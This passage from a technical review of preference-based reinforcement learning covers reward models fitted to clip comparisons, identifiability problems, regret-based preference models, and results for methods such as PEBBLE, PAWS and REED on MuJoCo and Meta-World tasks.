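The ensemble also helps decide which clips to show. The program draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs, has each of the three models predict the answer, and keeps the pairs on which the predictions vary most. If the models put the chance that the first clip wins at 90%, 50% and 10%, at least two of them are badly wrong, so a person's answer will be informative. Predictions of 75%, 72% and 69% suggest that the answer would add little. The program also skips a pair if all three models predict 50%, which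 makes sense when the clips are equally good, but not when none of the models has learned to tell them apart.

The researchers call this rule a crude approximation and found that it did harm on some tasks. They write that a program would ideally estimate how useful each answer would be, as *APRIL* did. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) uses much the same loop but draws its pairs at random.

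A selection rule can only choose from clips the agent has produced. Suppose that halfway through training the walker takes its first clean stride. The reward model was never trained on anything similar, so its prediction is close to arbitrary and may be lower than for the familiar shuffle. The policy then learns to avoid the stride, so nobody judges it and the error persists. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, describes this problem and tests for it with a task in which the agent must make ten correct choices in a row between two options, which random play achieves on average once in 1,024 attempts.

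Freire and colleagues tried slowing down the policy's learning, adding a bonus for unfamiliar states, and making one action in ten random while recording clips. All three helped on the ten-choice task. The random actions gave the most stable results overall, while the bonus did badly on two tasks with many possible states, probably because the agent explored too much. A program made the comparisons in these experiments, so human error did not affect the results.

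### What equal-length clips leave undetermined

Some facts about a reward can't be recovered from comparisons, no matter how many are collected. For example, adding 0.5 to the reward at every step raises the sum for any 60-step clip by 30, so the difference between any two such clips stays the same, and so does the predicted answer.

The walker's survival bonus is a constant of this kind. If the walker stays upright in both clips, the predicted preferences are the same whether the bonus is 0, 1 or 5. But the size of the bonus can determine whether a half-trained walker keeps trying to walk or learns to stand still. Because the comparisons don't determine the bonus, the value the network learns depends on its initialization and training.

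In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give an even starker example. An agent that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal will hurry there. If 2 is added to the reward for every step, the agent gains 1 point for each step it stays away, so the best policy is never to reach the goal. One of Freire and colleagues' diagnostic tasks uses the same reversal. The agent can move back and forth between two states or end the episode, and every step is worth +1 in one version and −1 in the other. Any two clips of equal length are tied in both versions, so comparisons give identical answers, even though the agent should keep moving in the first version and end the episode in the second.

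Fixing the episode length removes the problem. If every episode lasts 1,000 steps, adding a constant c to the reward at each step adds 1,000c to every return, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* fixed the length by no longer ending episodes when the robot fell. It used a penalty instead, which the agent had to learn about from the comparisons. The paper gave a different reason for this change, which was that ending an episode after a fall gives the agent information about the task that no human provided. Knox and colleagues suggest that the problem with constants may also explain why fixed lengths became common. The appendix to *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) advises researchers who fix the length to explain what bias this introduces.

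Shifting the predicted rewards to a mean of 0 only replaces an arbitrary constant with a conventional one. If episodes could still end early, a clumsy walker's below-average rewards would be negative, so it would again get a higher total by falling.

Another remedy is to treat a finished episode as continuing in a dead state where every step is worth 0, and to include clips that run into it. Suppose one clip shows 60 steps of walking and the other shows 20 steps of walking, a fall and 40 dead steps. A constant c added to the reward for each step before the episode ends adds 60c to one sum and 20c to the other, so the human's answer carries information about c. In Knox and colleagues' small grid worlds with episodes of varying length, the standard method failed catastrophically without this fix.

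Comparisons can also hide how large a reward is. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action with a reward of 0 and a gamble that wins or loses with equal probability. Losing has a reward of −10. The gamble is worth taking if winning has a reward of 11, but not if it has a reward of 9. A person who compares the outcomes without error prefers winning to safety and safety to losing in both cases, so only the rate of mistakes distinguishes them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person would choose safety over winning about 17 times in a million if the reward for winning were 11 and about 123 times in a million if it were 9. No experiment with a few hundred comparisons could tell these rates apart.

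In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) judge whether a gap in the information from comparisons matters by what the reward will be used for. If all the rewards that fit the comparisons have the same best policies, an agent can train on any of them. Adding a constant to the reward at every step keeps the best policies the same when episodes have a fixed length, but can change them when episode length varies.

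### Does a preference express reward or regret?

The standard model assumes that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards, but Knox and colleagues argue that they often don't. In their example, an agent on a grid loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and the other shows two steps away from it. Both sums are −2, so the model predicts a 50% chance of each being preferred, although most viewers would pick the clip that approaches the goal.

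Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by *regret*, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. Let V(s) be the highest return that an agent can still earn from state s. If chance plays no part, the regret of a clip is

regret = V(start) − [sum of rewards + V(end)]

An agent that starts five steps from the goal has V = −5. If it takes two steps towards the goal, it earns a reward of −2 and ends at V = −3, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. If it takes two steps away, it also earns −2 but ends at V = −7, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The same logistic formula, with the lower regret favoured, gives the clip that moves towards the goal a 98% chance of being preferred.

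The benchmark formula and a human viewer can also disagree about the walker. Suppose one clip shows it lunging forward at 3 metres per second and starting to topple at the end, and another shows it walking steadily at 1 metre per second. With its default bonus, the formula gives the lunge about 4 points a step and the walk about 2, but a viewer who sees the fall coming would choose the walk.

How people judge clips depends partly on their instructions. The contractors in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* were told to judge only events they saw in the clip, which pushes them towards judging by summed reward and would favour the lunge. Knox and colleagues accept that people can probably judge either way and that training or interface design can influence them. Their model also assumes that people recognise good decisions when they see them, which is less likely when the viewer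 isn't an expert.

To test the two accounts, Knox and colleagues recruited people online and taught them to steer a delivery van around a 10 × 10 grid, explaining the rewards as dollars. After removing participants who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

| Model of the preferences | Average loss | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
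| Summed reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The regret model predicted the answers better than the other model, but neither predicted them well. With only about 18 to 90 preferences, rewards learned with the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often. With more preferences, both models led to near-optimal driving, and the regret model usually did slightly better. This is good evidence that people consider where a clip is heading, but it comes from a grid task whose rewards the participants had been taught, and none of them judged a gait.

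If people do judge by regret, it is surprising that methods based on summed reward work at all. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. A network fitted to such answers learns the *optimal advantage* instead of a reward. The optimal advantage is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for every other action, by the amount of long-run reward lost by taking that action. An agent that treats it as its reward still finds the same best policies, and learns faster because the reward at each step immediately shows whether the action was good. The optimal advantage is a shaped reward in Ng, Harada and Russell's sense, with V as the potential.

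This only works if the best action in every state scores exactly 0, and comparisons of equal-length clips can't ensure that. If the learned scores are slightly too high, the agent may find a loop with a positive total and repeat it without ever finishing the task. If they are slightly too low, it will end the episode as soon as it can. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 tests in small grid worlds, comparing agents that treated the scores as a reward with agents that took the highest-scoring action in each state. Performance differed in only 75 tests, and in 73 of those the total score around the best loop correctly predicted which agent would do better.

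### Learning a policy without a reward model

If answers already indicate which actions are best, the reward model may be an unnecessary detour. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, leave it out. They use a form of reinforcement learning in which the agent also earns something for keeping its actions varied. In that setting, the optimal advantage A of an action is tied to the probability π with which the best policy chooses it:

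A(s, a) = α ln π(a | s)

The constant α sets the weight given to variety. Hejna and colleagues substitute the right-hand side into the regret model, so a clip's score becomes the discounted sum of α ln π over its steps. The cross-entropy loss stays the same, but training now changes the policy directly.

For example, suppose α is 1, there is no discounting, and two clips have two steps each. The policy gives each action in the preferred clip a probability of 0.5 and each action in the other clip 0.25. The predicted chance that the person prefers the clip they chose is then 0.5² / (0.5² + 0.25²), or 80%, and training raises it by making the actions in that clip more likely. For continuous actions, probability densities replace probabilities.

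The method learns from recorded clips, so it needs no practice in the simulator. It also removes the undetermined constant, because the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1 and so no constant can be added to all of them. On Meta-World tasks with camera images, the method matched approaches that use reinforcement learning, trained 1.6 times as fast and needed a quarter of the parameters. With more comparisons per clip, it beat them on five of six tasks. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on the method for similar reasons, citing the doubts about summed reward and the computational difficulty of the reinforcement learning phase.

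Other methods that skip the reward model rewrite the Bradley–Terry formula in terms of an action's long-run value, or train a policy to resemble a learned summary of good behaviour. These methods share a weakness when data are scarce. Hejna and colleagues show that many policies fit a limited set of comparisons equally well, including some that favour actions found in none of the clips, so in practice the loss needs an extra term that keeps the policy close to the recordings. In the experiments of *PAWS*, contrastive preference learning with 50 comparisons succeeded on 43% of attempts across ten Meta-World tasks, while a policy that imitated every recorded clip, good or bad, succeeded on 46%. With 500 comparisons it reached 68%, against 57% for imitation. Methods that skip the reward model also produce no separate reward to which an engineer could add a term.

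### Which steps earned the preference?

A person compares whole clips, but most algorithms for training the policy need a reward for each step. If the rewards over a five-step clip must add up to 10, the network can give each step 2, or give one step 10 and the others 0. Both divisions predict the same choice between clips. Only the variety of clips in the data and the network's tendency to treat similar states alike favor a sensible division.

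*PAWS* avoids dividing the credit. Like the regret model, it learns an advantage for each step, but it only uses the total A over a segment. Each recorded segment receives a weight

w = exp(A / λ)

and the policy learns to imitate all the segments in proportion to their weights. The number λ controls how selective this is. With λ at 1, segments with totals of 2, 1, 0 and −1 receive weights of about 7.4, 2.7, 1 and 0.4, so the best one counts for nearly two-thirds. Instead of setting λ directly, the user chooses how many segments should effectively count:

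effective number = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

In this example it is about 2.1 out of 4. The Meta-World experiments set it at 10% of the data.

To test whether keeping segments whole matters, the researchers also trained policies on the same learned advantages one step at a time. They tried two network designs for each version, and the table gives the average success rates on the ten tasks.

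| Comparisons | Whole segments | Single steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 51–52% | 40–44% |
| 500 | 78% | 63–67% |

In a further test, they trained the advantage on 64-step segments and shortened them only when updating the policy. Success fell from 78% with 64-step segments to 64% with 8-step segments.

In these tests, a program answered the comparisons by choosing the segment whose actions an expert policy was more likely to take. That is close to judging by regret, so the labels suited the method's assumptions. Ten people also labelled 50 pairs each for two of the tasks. The better version of *PAWS* succeeded 86% of the time at opening a door, compared with 77% for the best rival. For pressing a button, the figures were 57% and 55%, a difference well within the margin of error.

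The recordings also suited a method that judges whole segments, because they came from four policies of different skill and a segment tended to be good or bad throughout. *PAWS* gives every step in a segment the same weight, so if a walker takes five good strides and then stumbles, the policy learns to imitate the stumble as strongly as the strides.

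## Can an agent trained on comparisons match one trained on the benchmark's own reward?

Experimenters test this by training one agent on the benchmark reward and another only on comparisons, then scoring both with the benchmark reward. If the scores match, the comparisons contained enough information to replace the benchmark reward in training on that task.

### The 2017 experiment

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* ran this test on eight MuJoCo tasks. Most of the people who compared clips were contractors unfamiliar with the tasks and the algorithm. They worked from a short description of each task:

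| Task | What the contractors had to prefer |
|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | Robot's centre moves right; if tied, centre is higher |
| Walker | The same |
| Swimmer | Centre moves right as fast as possible |
| Cheetah | Robot moves right as fast as possible |
| Ant (four legs) | Robot stands upright, or failing that has its centre high; if tied, moves right faster |
| Reacher (an arm) | Tip of the arm is close to a target |
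| Pendulum | Pendulum points roughly up |
| Double pendulum | Both parts point roughly up, with the cart near the middle |

The description for Reacher added that being near the target for a while and far from it for a while is worse than staying at a middling distance throughout. Contractors therefore had both a goal and a rule for weighing the different moments of a clip together.

For each task, the researchers trained one agent on 700 human comparisons and others on 350, 700 or 1,400 comparisons from a synthetic teacher, which always chose the clip with the higher total benchmark reward. They also trained agents on the benchmark reward itself. All the agents used the same algorithm, TRPO.

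On all eight tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched the average scores of agents trained on the benchmark's own reward, but their training was less stable and varied more from run to run. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, they did slightly better than the agents that had the benchmark reward.

Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. At worst, 700 human answers trained the agent about as well as 350 error-free synthetic ones. On Ant, however, human comparisons clearly outperformed synthetic ones. The researchers attribute this to the instruction that told contractors to prioritize standing upright. The benchmark reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. Because the experimenters wrote the contractors' instruction, the Ant result partly compares two hand-designed objectives,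 one in English and one in code.

The evidence for human comparisons is weaker than for synthetic ones. Each human result comes from a single run, while the others average five, and a single run is weak evidence about a method whose results vary this much. One of the researchers also labelled Reacher and Cheetah because time was short. The scores can't measure performance on behaviours that have no benchmark reward, such as the backflips the researchers trained separately.

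### How a learned reward can beat the formula behind its labels

Surprisingly, an agent can score higher on the benchmark's own reward when it is trained on a learned imitation of that reward than when it is trained on the reward itself. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* suggests that the learned reward may be better shaped, because it gives credit to any behaviour that is usually followed by reward.

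Suppose the hopper crouches and then leaps, and the formula gives 0 for the crouch and 4 for the leap. The reward model is trained only on comparisons, in which clips with a crouch and a leap beat clips with neither. If nearly every crouch in the recordings leads to a leap, giving 2 to each fits the comparisons as well as giving 0 and 4. An agent that has learned to crouch but not to leap would then receive 2 for crouching instead of the formula's 0, so it keeps crouching, and from a crouch it is more likely to discover the leap. *PAWS* tries to avoid this freedom in dividing credit, but here it helps.

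When a leap follows the crouch, the learned reward gives the crouch 2 more than the formula does and the leap 2 less, so the differences cancel, as they do in Ng, Harada and Russell's potential-based shaping. But an agent that crouches repeatedly without leaping gains an extra 2 each time. The synthetic teacher would rank clips of this no higher than clips of standing still, and the reward model would then have to lower the value of a crouch. This correction can only happen if the teacher is given clips of the new behaviour.

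This kind of shaping is also limited to short delays, because the synthetic teacher's answer depends only on the reward inside a clip. Training therefore does little to make the model reward a movement whose benefit comes more than 1.5 seconds later.

Another possible reason is that people judge clips by regret, in which case the network learns the optimal advantage, which is already a shaped reward. Knox and colleagues point out that Ng, Harada and Russell had singled out the potential function used in this shaping because it makes the agent's learning problem especially easy. This explanation could apply only to the human comparisons. It can't explain the result with 1,400 comparisons, because the synthetic teacher added up the rewards in each clip and ignored the state it ended in.

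Evidence from other tasks supports the shaping explanation. In Enduro, a racing video game that the same researchers tested, an agent that acts at random rarely overtakes a car, so it learns little from the game's score. Contractors tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their answers outperformed one trained with the same algorithm on the score. Some researchers deliberately use comparisons to shape rewards. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) describes earlier work by Memarian and colleagues, who used a success signal to rank whole runs, then applied preference learning to get a dense reward that ranked them in the same order.

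Shaping may not fully explain the advantage at 1,400 comparisons, which was small. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* also mentions the relative scale of the rewards and the use of an entropy bonus, which encourages the agent to vary its actions. The researchers added this bonus when training agents on a learned reward, because a reward that keeps changing requires more exploration. None of the paper's ablations (tests that remove or replace one part of the method) separates these causes.

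### Changes to the tasks, and whom they helped

The researchers' changes to the standard tasks affect how fair the test was to the agents that learned from comparisons. Replacing early endings with a penalty for falling removed a hint these agents could have used, but it also made every episode the same length, so the undetermined constant in their learned reward did not matter.

The change probably made learning harder for agents trained on the benchmark reward. A fallen robot may now spend the rest of the episode on the ground, where it learns little about walking, instead of starting again as it would in the standard walker task. This affects both kinds of agent, but it means their scores aren't directly comparable with published scores on the standard tasks.

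Removing the torque penalty helped the agents trained on human comparisons, which would otherwise have lost points for something the human teachers could not see. The change was unnecessary for the synthetic teacher, which could have computed the penalty. With the current default weight, the penalty hardly affects the walker's score, but without it nothing in the reward discourages a wasteful or violent gait.

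The choice of tasks favoured comparisons too. All eight reward functions were polynomials of degree two or lower in the reward model's inputs. A small network can fit such functions easily, and the researchers say they could have used a simpler model if they had cared only about these tasks. Some benchmark rewards take other forms. The walker reward in the DeepMind Control Suite, for example, multiplies a score for standing by a score for moving, as *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes.

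### Which parts of the method mattered

The researchers then changed one part of the method at a time, using 700 synthetic comparisons and five runs for each version.

In one version, the teacher gave the exact total reward of each clip, and the network learned to predict it. A score contains more information than a comparison, yet comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks. The researchers think this is probably because the size of the rewards varies widely. Suppose a clumsy clip has a total of 2 and a skilled one has a total of 200. Squared error, the usual measure of fit for scores, is 400 for a 10% mistake on the skilled clip but only 4 for predicting 0 for the clumsy one. The network therefore mostly fits the large totals and learns little about the small differences that matter early in training, whereas with comparisons it only has to put the clips in the right order.

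Another version compared single frames instead of 1.5-second clips. It performed much worse, and the researchers concluded that it would need far more comparisons to do as well. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. A single frame can show how high the walker's torso is, but a human viewer can't tell from it whether the robot is striding or toppling.

Collecting all the comparisons at the start also worked poorly, because the reward model then captured only part of the benchmark reward. In the video game Pong, for example, an agent trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to very long rallies.

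### Harder tasks and stronger baselines

Since 2017, researchers have repeated the test with better learning algorithms and robots that are harder to control. Comparisons can replace the benchmark reward on standard tasks if their number is unlimited. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared its method with SAC trained on the benchmark reward, over 10 million steps and five runs. The method matched or beat SAC on Walker2D, Hopper, Swimmer and a simulated humanoid, and its training was smoother. But it used 256 new synthetic comparisons for every network update, so a thousand updates would take 256,000 comparisons, far more than people could provide.

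*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) isolates the quality of the learned reward more directly. At each moment, the program simulates many possible action sequences and uses the reward to choose among them, instead of training a policy. This avoids a long period of practice, so a poor score points mainly to a poor reward. The paper's method looks for reward networks that agree with most of the answers in every batch. The baseline uses the reward-learning part of PEBBLE, a widely used preference-learning method. The results in the table come from tests with a synthetic teacher that made no mistakes. Higher scores are better, so negative scores are better the closer they are to zero.

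| Task | Benchmark reward | Batch cutting | PEBBLE's approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 149 | 138 | 143 |
| Walker | 473 | 459 | 444 |
| Humanoid standing up | 210 | 135 | 107 |
| Robot hand turning a cube | −0.14 | −0.20 | −0.28 |
| Robot hand turning a toy bunny | −0.16 | −0.22 | −0.35 |
| Four-legged robot rising onto its hind legs | −31 | −44 | −62 |

Both learned rewards came within about 7% of the benchmark's score on the pole and the walker, but reached only 64% and 51% of it on the humanoid. Human error can't explain this gap, because all the answers in these runs were correct. With five runs per task, the exact size of the gap is uncertain. When 10% of the answers were wrong, batch cutting scored 148 on the humanoid, higher than with perfect answers. With 30% wrong, it still reached 417 on the walker, while the other method fell from 444 to 277.

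Agents trained on real human comparisons have also matched the benchmark reward, though under favourable conditions. Rajaram and colleagues used existing sets of 100 to 500 labelled pairs to score a larger collection of recorded movements. They then trained a policy on those scores with an *offline* algorithm, which learns from recordings without further practice. They compared the results with those from the same algorithm trained on the benchmark reward, averaging over eight runs. In the table, the standard model is Preference Transformer, a network fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula, and returns are normalised.

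| Recordings | Benchmark reward | Standard reward model | Rajaram and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mixed practice runs | 92 | 74 | 85 |
| Hopper, including expert runs | 81 | 90 | 80 |
| Walker, mixed practice runs | 78 | 74 | 78 |
| Walker, including expert runs | 108 | 110 | 108 |
| Kitchen robot, "partial" set | 45 | 59 | 65 |
| Kitchen robot, "mixed" set | 54 | 53 | 51 |

Agents trained on the learned rewards scored about as well as those trained on the benchmark reward on most of these sets, but worse on the hopper's practice runs. A matching return doesn't prove that the model has recovered the benchmark reward. On the hopper recordings that include expert runs, the standard model's rewards were practically unrelated to the benchmark's step by step, with a correlation of −0.09. The policy trained on them still scored 90, against 81 for the benchmark, though the difference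 may be chance because the benchmark result had a standard deviation of 44.5 between runs. An offline algorithm also stays close to the recorded movements, so good recordings can lead to a high score even when the reward is poor.

When the comparisons come from people, an agent's return may also depend on how the reward model is trained. Muslimani and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each person's comparisons for Reacher. Agents had an average return of −30.6 when the reward model was trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, and −23.3 when it was trained with a loss based on the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (closer to zero is better). The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

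*PAWS* also reports the scores of the SAC policies that produced its recordings, and how closely its agent matched them depended on the task. With 500 synthetic comparisons, the better version of *PAWS* reached 94% of the best SAC policy's return on Ant and Walker2D, 81% on Hopper and 59% on HalfCheetah. Across the ten Meta-World tasks, it succeeded 78% of the time on average, against 95% for the best SAC policies. It opened doors 98% of the time and closed windows 99% of the time, about as often as SAC, but pushed a puck back to a target only 56% of the time, against 97% for SAC. Some of this gap arose because SAC could try new movements for hundreds of thousands of steps, while *PAWS* had to learn from recordings, three-quarters of which came from weaker policies.

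Some tasks remain difficult even when the agent can practise. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that plans ahead with learned models and seeks out situations in which those models are uncertain. It practised for a million steps on each of ten Meta-World tasks. With 500 synthetic comparisons, its success rate for closing a door was 98%, averaged over all of training. It averaged 36% at sweeping an object into a hole with 5,000 comparisons, and 30% at hammering a nail with 10,000. These averages include early failures, so they understate the agent's final skill. The paper compares the method with three other preference-based methods, so the results indicate which tasks are hard but don't measure how far the agent fell short of one trained on the benchmark reward. Exploration accounts for part of the difficulty, since a version that neither sought out uncertainty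 nor used it to choose clips averaged only 1% on the sweeping task.

On legged robots, learned rewards have matched carefully tuned hand-designed ones. *MAPL* (2026) trained each reward model on 500 pairs of runs, with the language model GPT-5-mini in place of human judges. On every terrain, its policies matched or exceeded the returns of policies trained on well-tuned expert rewards. An earlier method, LAPP, failed to produce useful policies when it relied on its learned reward alone, so the number of comparisons wasn't the only factor. The evaluation measured how closely each robot followed the commanded velocity, which doesn't capture slipping feet, jerky movements or wasted effort.

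## How many comparisons and how much practice does preference learning need?

An agent that learns from comparisons needs both human answers and practice steps in its environment. A hand-designed reward needs no answers, but the designer usually restarts training after every revision. Suppose a walker needs a million steps to learn and its designer revises the reward nine times. The ten training runs take ten million steps. A preference learner that succeeds on the first attempt takes one million steps and perhaps 1,400 comparisons. At 125 steps a second, the nine million steps it saves amount to 20 hours of walking, which matters little in a simulator but a great deal on a real robot.

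An agent that learns slowly needs human feedback over a longer stretch of practice, because the reward model has to be updated as the agent's movements change. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) argued in *PEBBLE* that the slow-learning on-policy algorithms used in the 2017 experiments therefore required more human feedback than necessary.

### How PEBBLE saves comparisons

An untrained walker twitches and falls over, and a person learns little from comparing two collapses. PEBBLE therefore lets the agent explore for 10,000 steps before it asks anyone anything. During this time the agent trains on an *intrinsic reward*, which the program computes from the agent's own experience without reference to any task:

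r = log(distance from the current state to its k-th nearest neighbour)

The neighbours are states the agent has already visited. A familiar crouch has many stored states close by, so it earns little reward, while a new posture earns more until it too becomes familiar. The agent therefore spreads its visits over as many different states as it can, which raises the entropy of its states. As a result, the first clips people see show more varied and coherent movements.

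After that, training alternates between comparisons and practice. In the locomotion tasks, the program pauses every 20,000 steps, or about 20 episodes, and shows the teacher a batch of pairs. With a budget of 1,400 comparisons, the walker's teacher answers 140 per batch, so the comparisons end after ten batches and the agent continues training with a fixed reward model. PEBBLE usually picks the pairs for which the predicted preference is closest to 50–50. An older rule picks the pairs on which the reward models disagree. Both rules worked better than random selection on a four-legged robot but made no difference on the walker and the cheetah.

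PEBBLE trains its policy with SAC, which reuses old steps, so the rewards stored with those steps go out of date when the reward model changes. Suppose the first reward model gives a shuffling gait 0.8 per step and the next, trained on more answers, gives it 0.2. Without rescoring, SAC would keep learning from thousands of stored shuffling steps marked 0.8. PEBBLE therefore rescores the whole buffer after every batch of answers, which takes computing time but no extra practice or human effort. When Lee and colleagues added the parts one at a time on the four-legged robot, rescoring improved performance substantially and the initial exploration improved it further.

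### From 1,400 comparisons to 50,000

With 1,400 comparisons from a synthetic teacher, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the benchmark reward in three Control Suite tasks: a running cheetah, a walking biped and a walking quadruped. Lee and colleagues also rebuilt the 2017 method around PPO, a newer on-policy algorithm, but even with 2,100 comparisons this baseline did not match PPO trained on the benchmark reward. Adding PEBBLE's exploration phase improved the baseline on the biped and the quadruped, so the choice of algorithm accounts for only part of PEBBLE's advantage.

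Other groups have found a larger gap between PEBBLE and the benchmark reward. *REBEL* (Chakraborty, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2023) reports that PEBBLE reached a return of about 500 on the Control Suite walker, where the maximum is 1,000. Performance clearly depends on the number of comparisons and the details of training, so 1,400 is better read as the number of comparisons that worked in one set of experiments than as a threshold.

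Manipulation takes far more comparisons than locomotion. PEBBLE also matched SAC on six Meta-World tasks, but with budgets of 2,500 to 10,000 comparisons for closing a drawer, opening a window, opening a door and pressing a button. For opening a drawer and sweeping an object into a hole, the budgets were 25,000 and 50,000. Part of the reason is that these tasks come in stages. Hejna and Sadigh (2022) point out in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* that nobody can judge where a robot moves a block until it has learned to grasp the block. Each comparison also covered less behaviour, because the clips were ten steps long, compared with 50 for locomotion.

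People needed far fewer comparisons to teach PEBBLE behaviours that have no benchmark reward. The researchers trained a one-legged hopper to do a backflip with 50 comparisons, down from 900 in the 2017 experiments, and a quadruped to wave a front leg with 200. This is consistent with the 1,400, because a backflip only has to look right to the person teaching it, while the benchmark test requires the agent to match the return of one that receives the formula's reward at every step. No one scored the two backflips on a common scale, so the drop from 900 to 50 is only a rough measure of progress.

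### Getting more out of each answer

Later methods mostly keep PEBBLE's loop and change one part of it. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, tested several of them side by side:

- SURF makes extra training data from the answers it has. When the reward model is very confident about a pair that nobody has judged, the program treats the prediction as an answer, called a *pseudo-label*. It also crops judged clips to slightly shorter ones and keeps the original answer.
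- RUNE changes how the agent explores. It adds a bonus where the reward models disagree, so the agent seeks out movements about which an answer would be informative.
- Meta-Reward-Net adjusts the reward model partly according to how well the policy trained on it performs.
- REED, Metcalf and colleagues' own method, teaches the reward model how the robot moves before asking it to judge movement.

REED's reward model first turns each state and action into a list of numbers, an *encoding*, and uses it to predict the encoding of the next state. Training this prediction requires no human answers, so the program can use every step the agent has taken. A single linear layer then converts the encoding into a reward, and only this layer depends directly on the comparisons. If two different sets of torques both tip the walker forward, their encodings become similar, so an answer about one also affects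 the predicted reward for the other.

The table shows the results with a synthetic teacher, averaged over ten runs. A score of 1 means that, on average over training, the agent's return matched that of SAC trained on the benchmark reward. Slow early learning lowers the score even if the agent performs well by the end. The REED column shows the version that worked on every task.

| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | SURF | RUNE | Meta-Reward-Net | REED |
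|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 50 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Walker | 500 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Quadruped | 50 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| Quadruped | 500 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Cheetah | 50 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Cheetah | 500 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Button press | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
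| Button press | 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Sweep into hole | 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Sweep into hole | 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.47 |

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that REED with 50 comparisons performs like existing methods with 500. The table supports this only loosely. On the walker and the cheetah, REED with 50 comparisons scores somewhat below PEBBLE with 500. On the quadruped, the version in the table does worse than plain PEBBLE when both use 50, though a second version scored 0.65. That version failed on the manipulation tasks, where successive states look so alike that the network can meet its training objective by giving every state the same encoding. Sweeping remains hard for every method even with 10,000 comparisons. The gains are real but depend on the task. Since the methods alter different parts of the loop, an engineer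 could combine them.

*REBEL* changes how the program fits the reward. In addition to predicting people's answers, the reward model has to give the current policy a high return:

objective = fit to the answers + λ × (current policy's return under the new reward)

This keeps each new reward fairly close to the one the agent last trained on. Chakraborty and colleagues report reaching a similar return with up to 70% better sample efficiency than PEBBLE, with or without SURF, but they tested only the walker. The extra term also pushes the reward model to give high scores to whatever the agent already does. Metcalf and colleagues raise a similar concern about Meta-Reward-Net, where the policy might bias the reward used to evaluate it.

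Preference learning also needs fewer comparisons when they cover the agent's recent behaviour. Feedback on a stumble that the agent stopped making long ago does little to improve its current gait. The QPA method therefore draws its questions from behaviour close to the current policy's. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) similarly take clips only from the 50 most recent runs and favour those with high predicted returns.

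Researchers also replace comparisons with ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". A choice between two clips gives at most one bit of information, and the person has to watch both. A choice among three ratings gives up to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, for a single clip. However, the 2017 researchers found that people score clips less consistently than they compare them. Kharyal and colleagues use only the order of the ratings. They take one clip from each class, rank the clips by predicted return, and penalise the mean squared difference between rank and rating. If the ratings are 1, 2 and 0 and the predicted ranks are 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67. In tests with simulated ratings on robot tasks from Gym and the Control Suite, their method matched or beat comparison-based methods.

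### Savings that depend on earlier data

The largest reductions come from methods that reuse earlier learning. Hejna and Sadigh trained a reward model on ten earlier Meta-World tasks before adapting it to a new one. They used *meta-learning*, which searches for network weights that can fit any of the training tasks after a few small updates. After each batch of answers on the new task, the program goes back to these weights and adapts them to all the answers so far.

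On six new tasks, they allowed 2,500 comparisons, a twentieth of PEBBLE's largest budget of 50,000. Their agents still succeeded almost every time on nearly all the tasks, while PEBBLE learned nothing useful from so few comparisons. In a separate test, they trained a cheetah to run at a set speed. About 100 comparisons were enough, while PEBBLE fell well short with 1,000.

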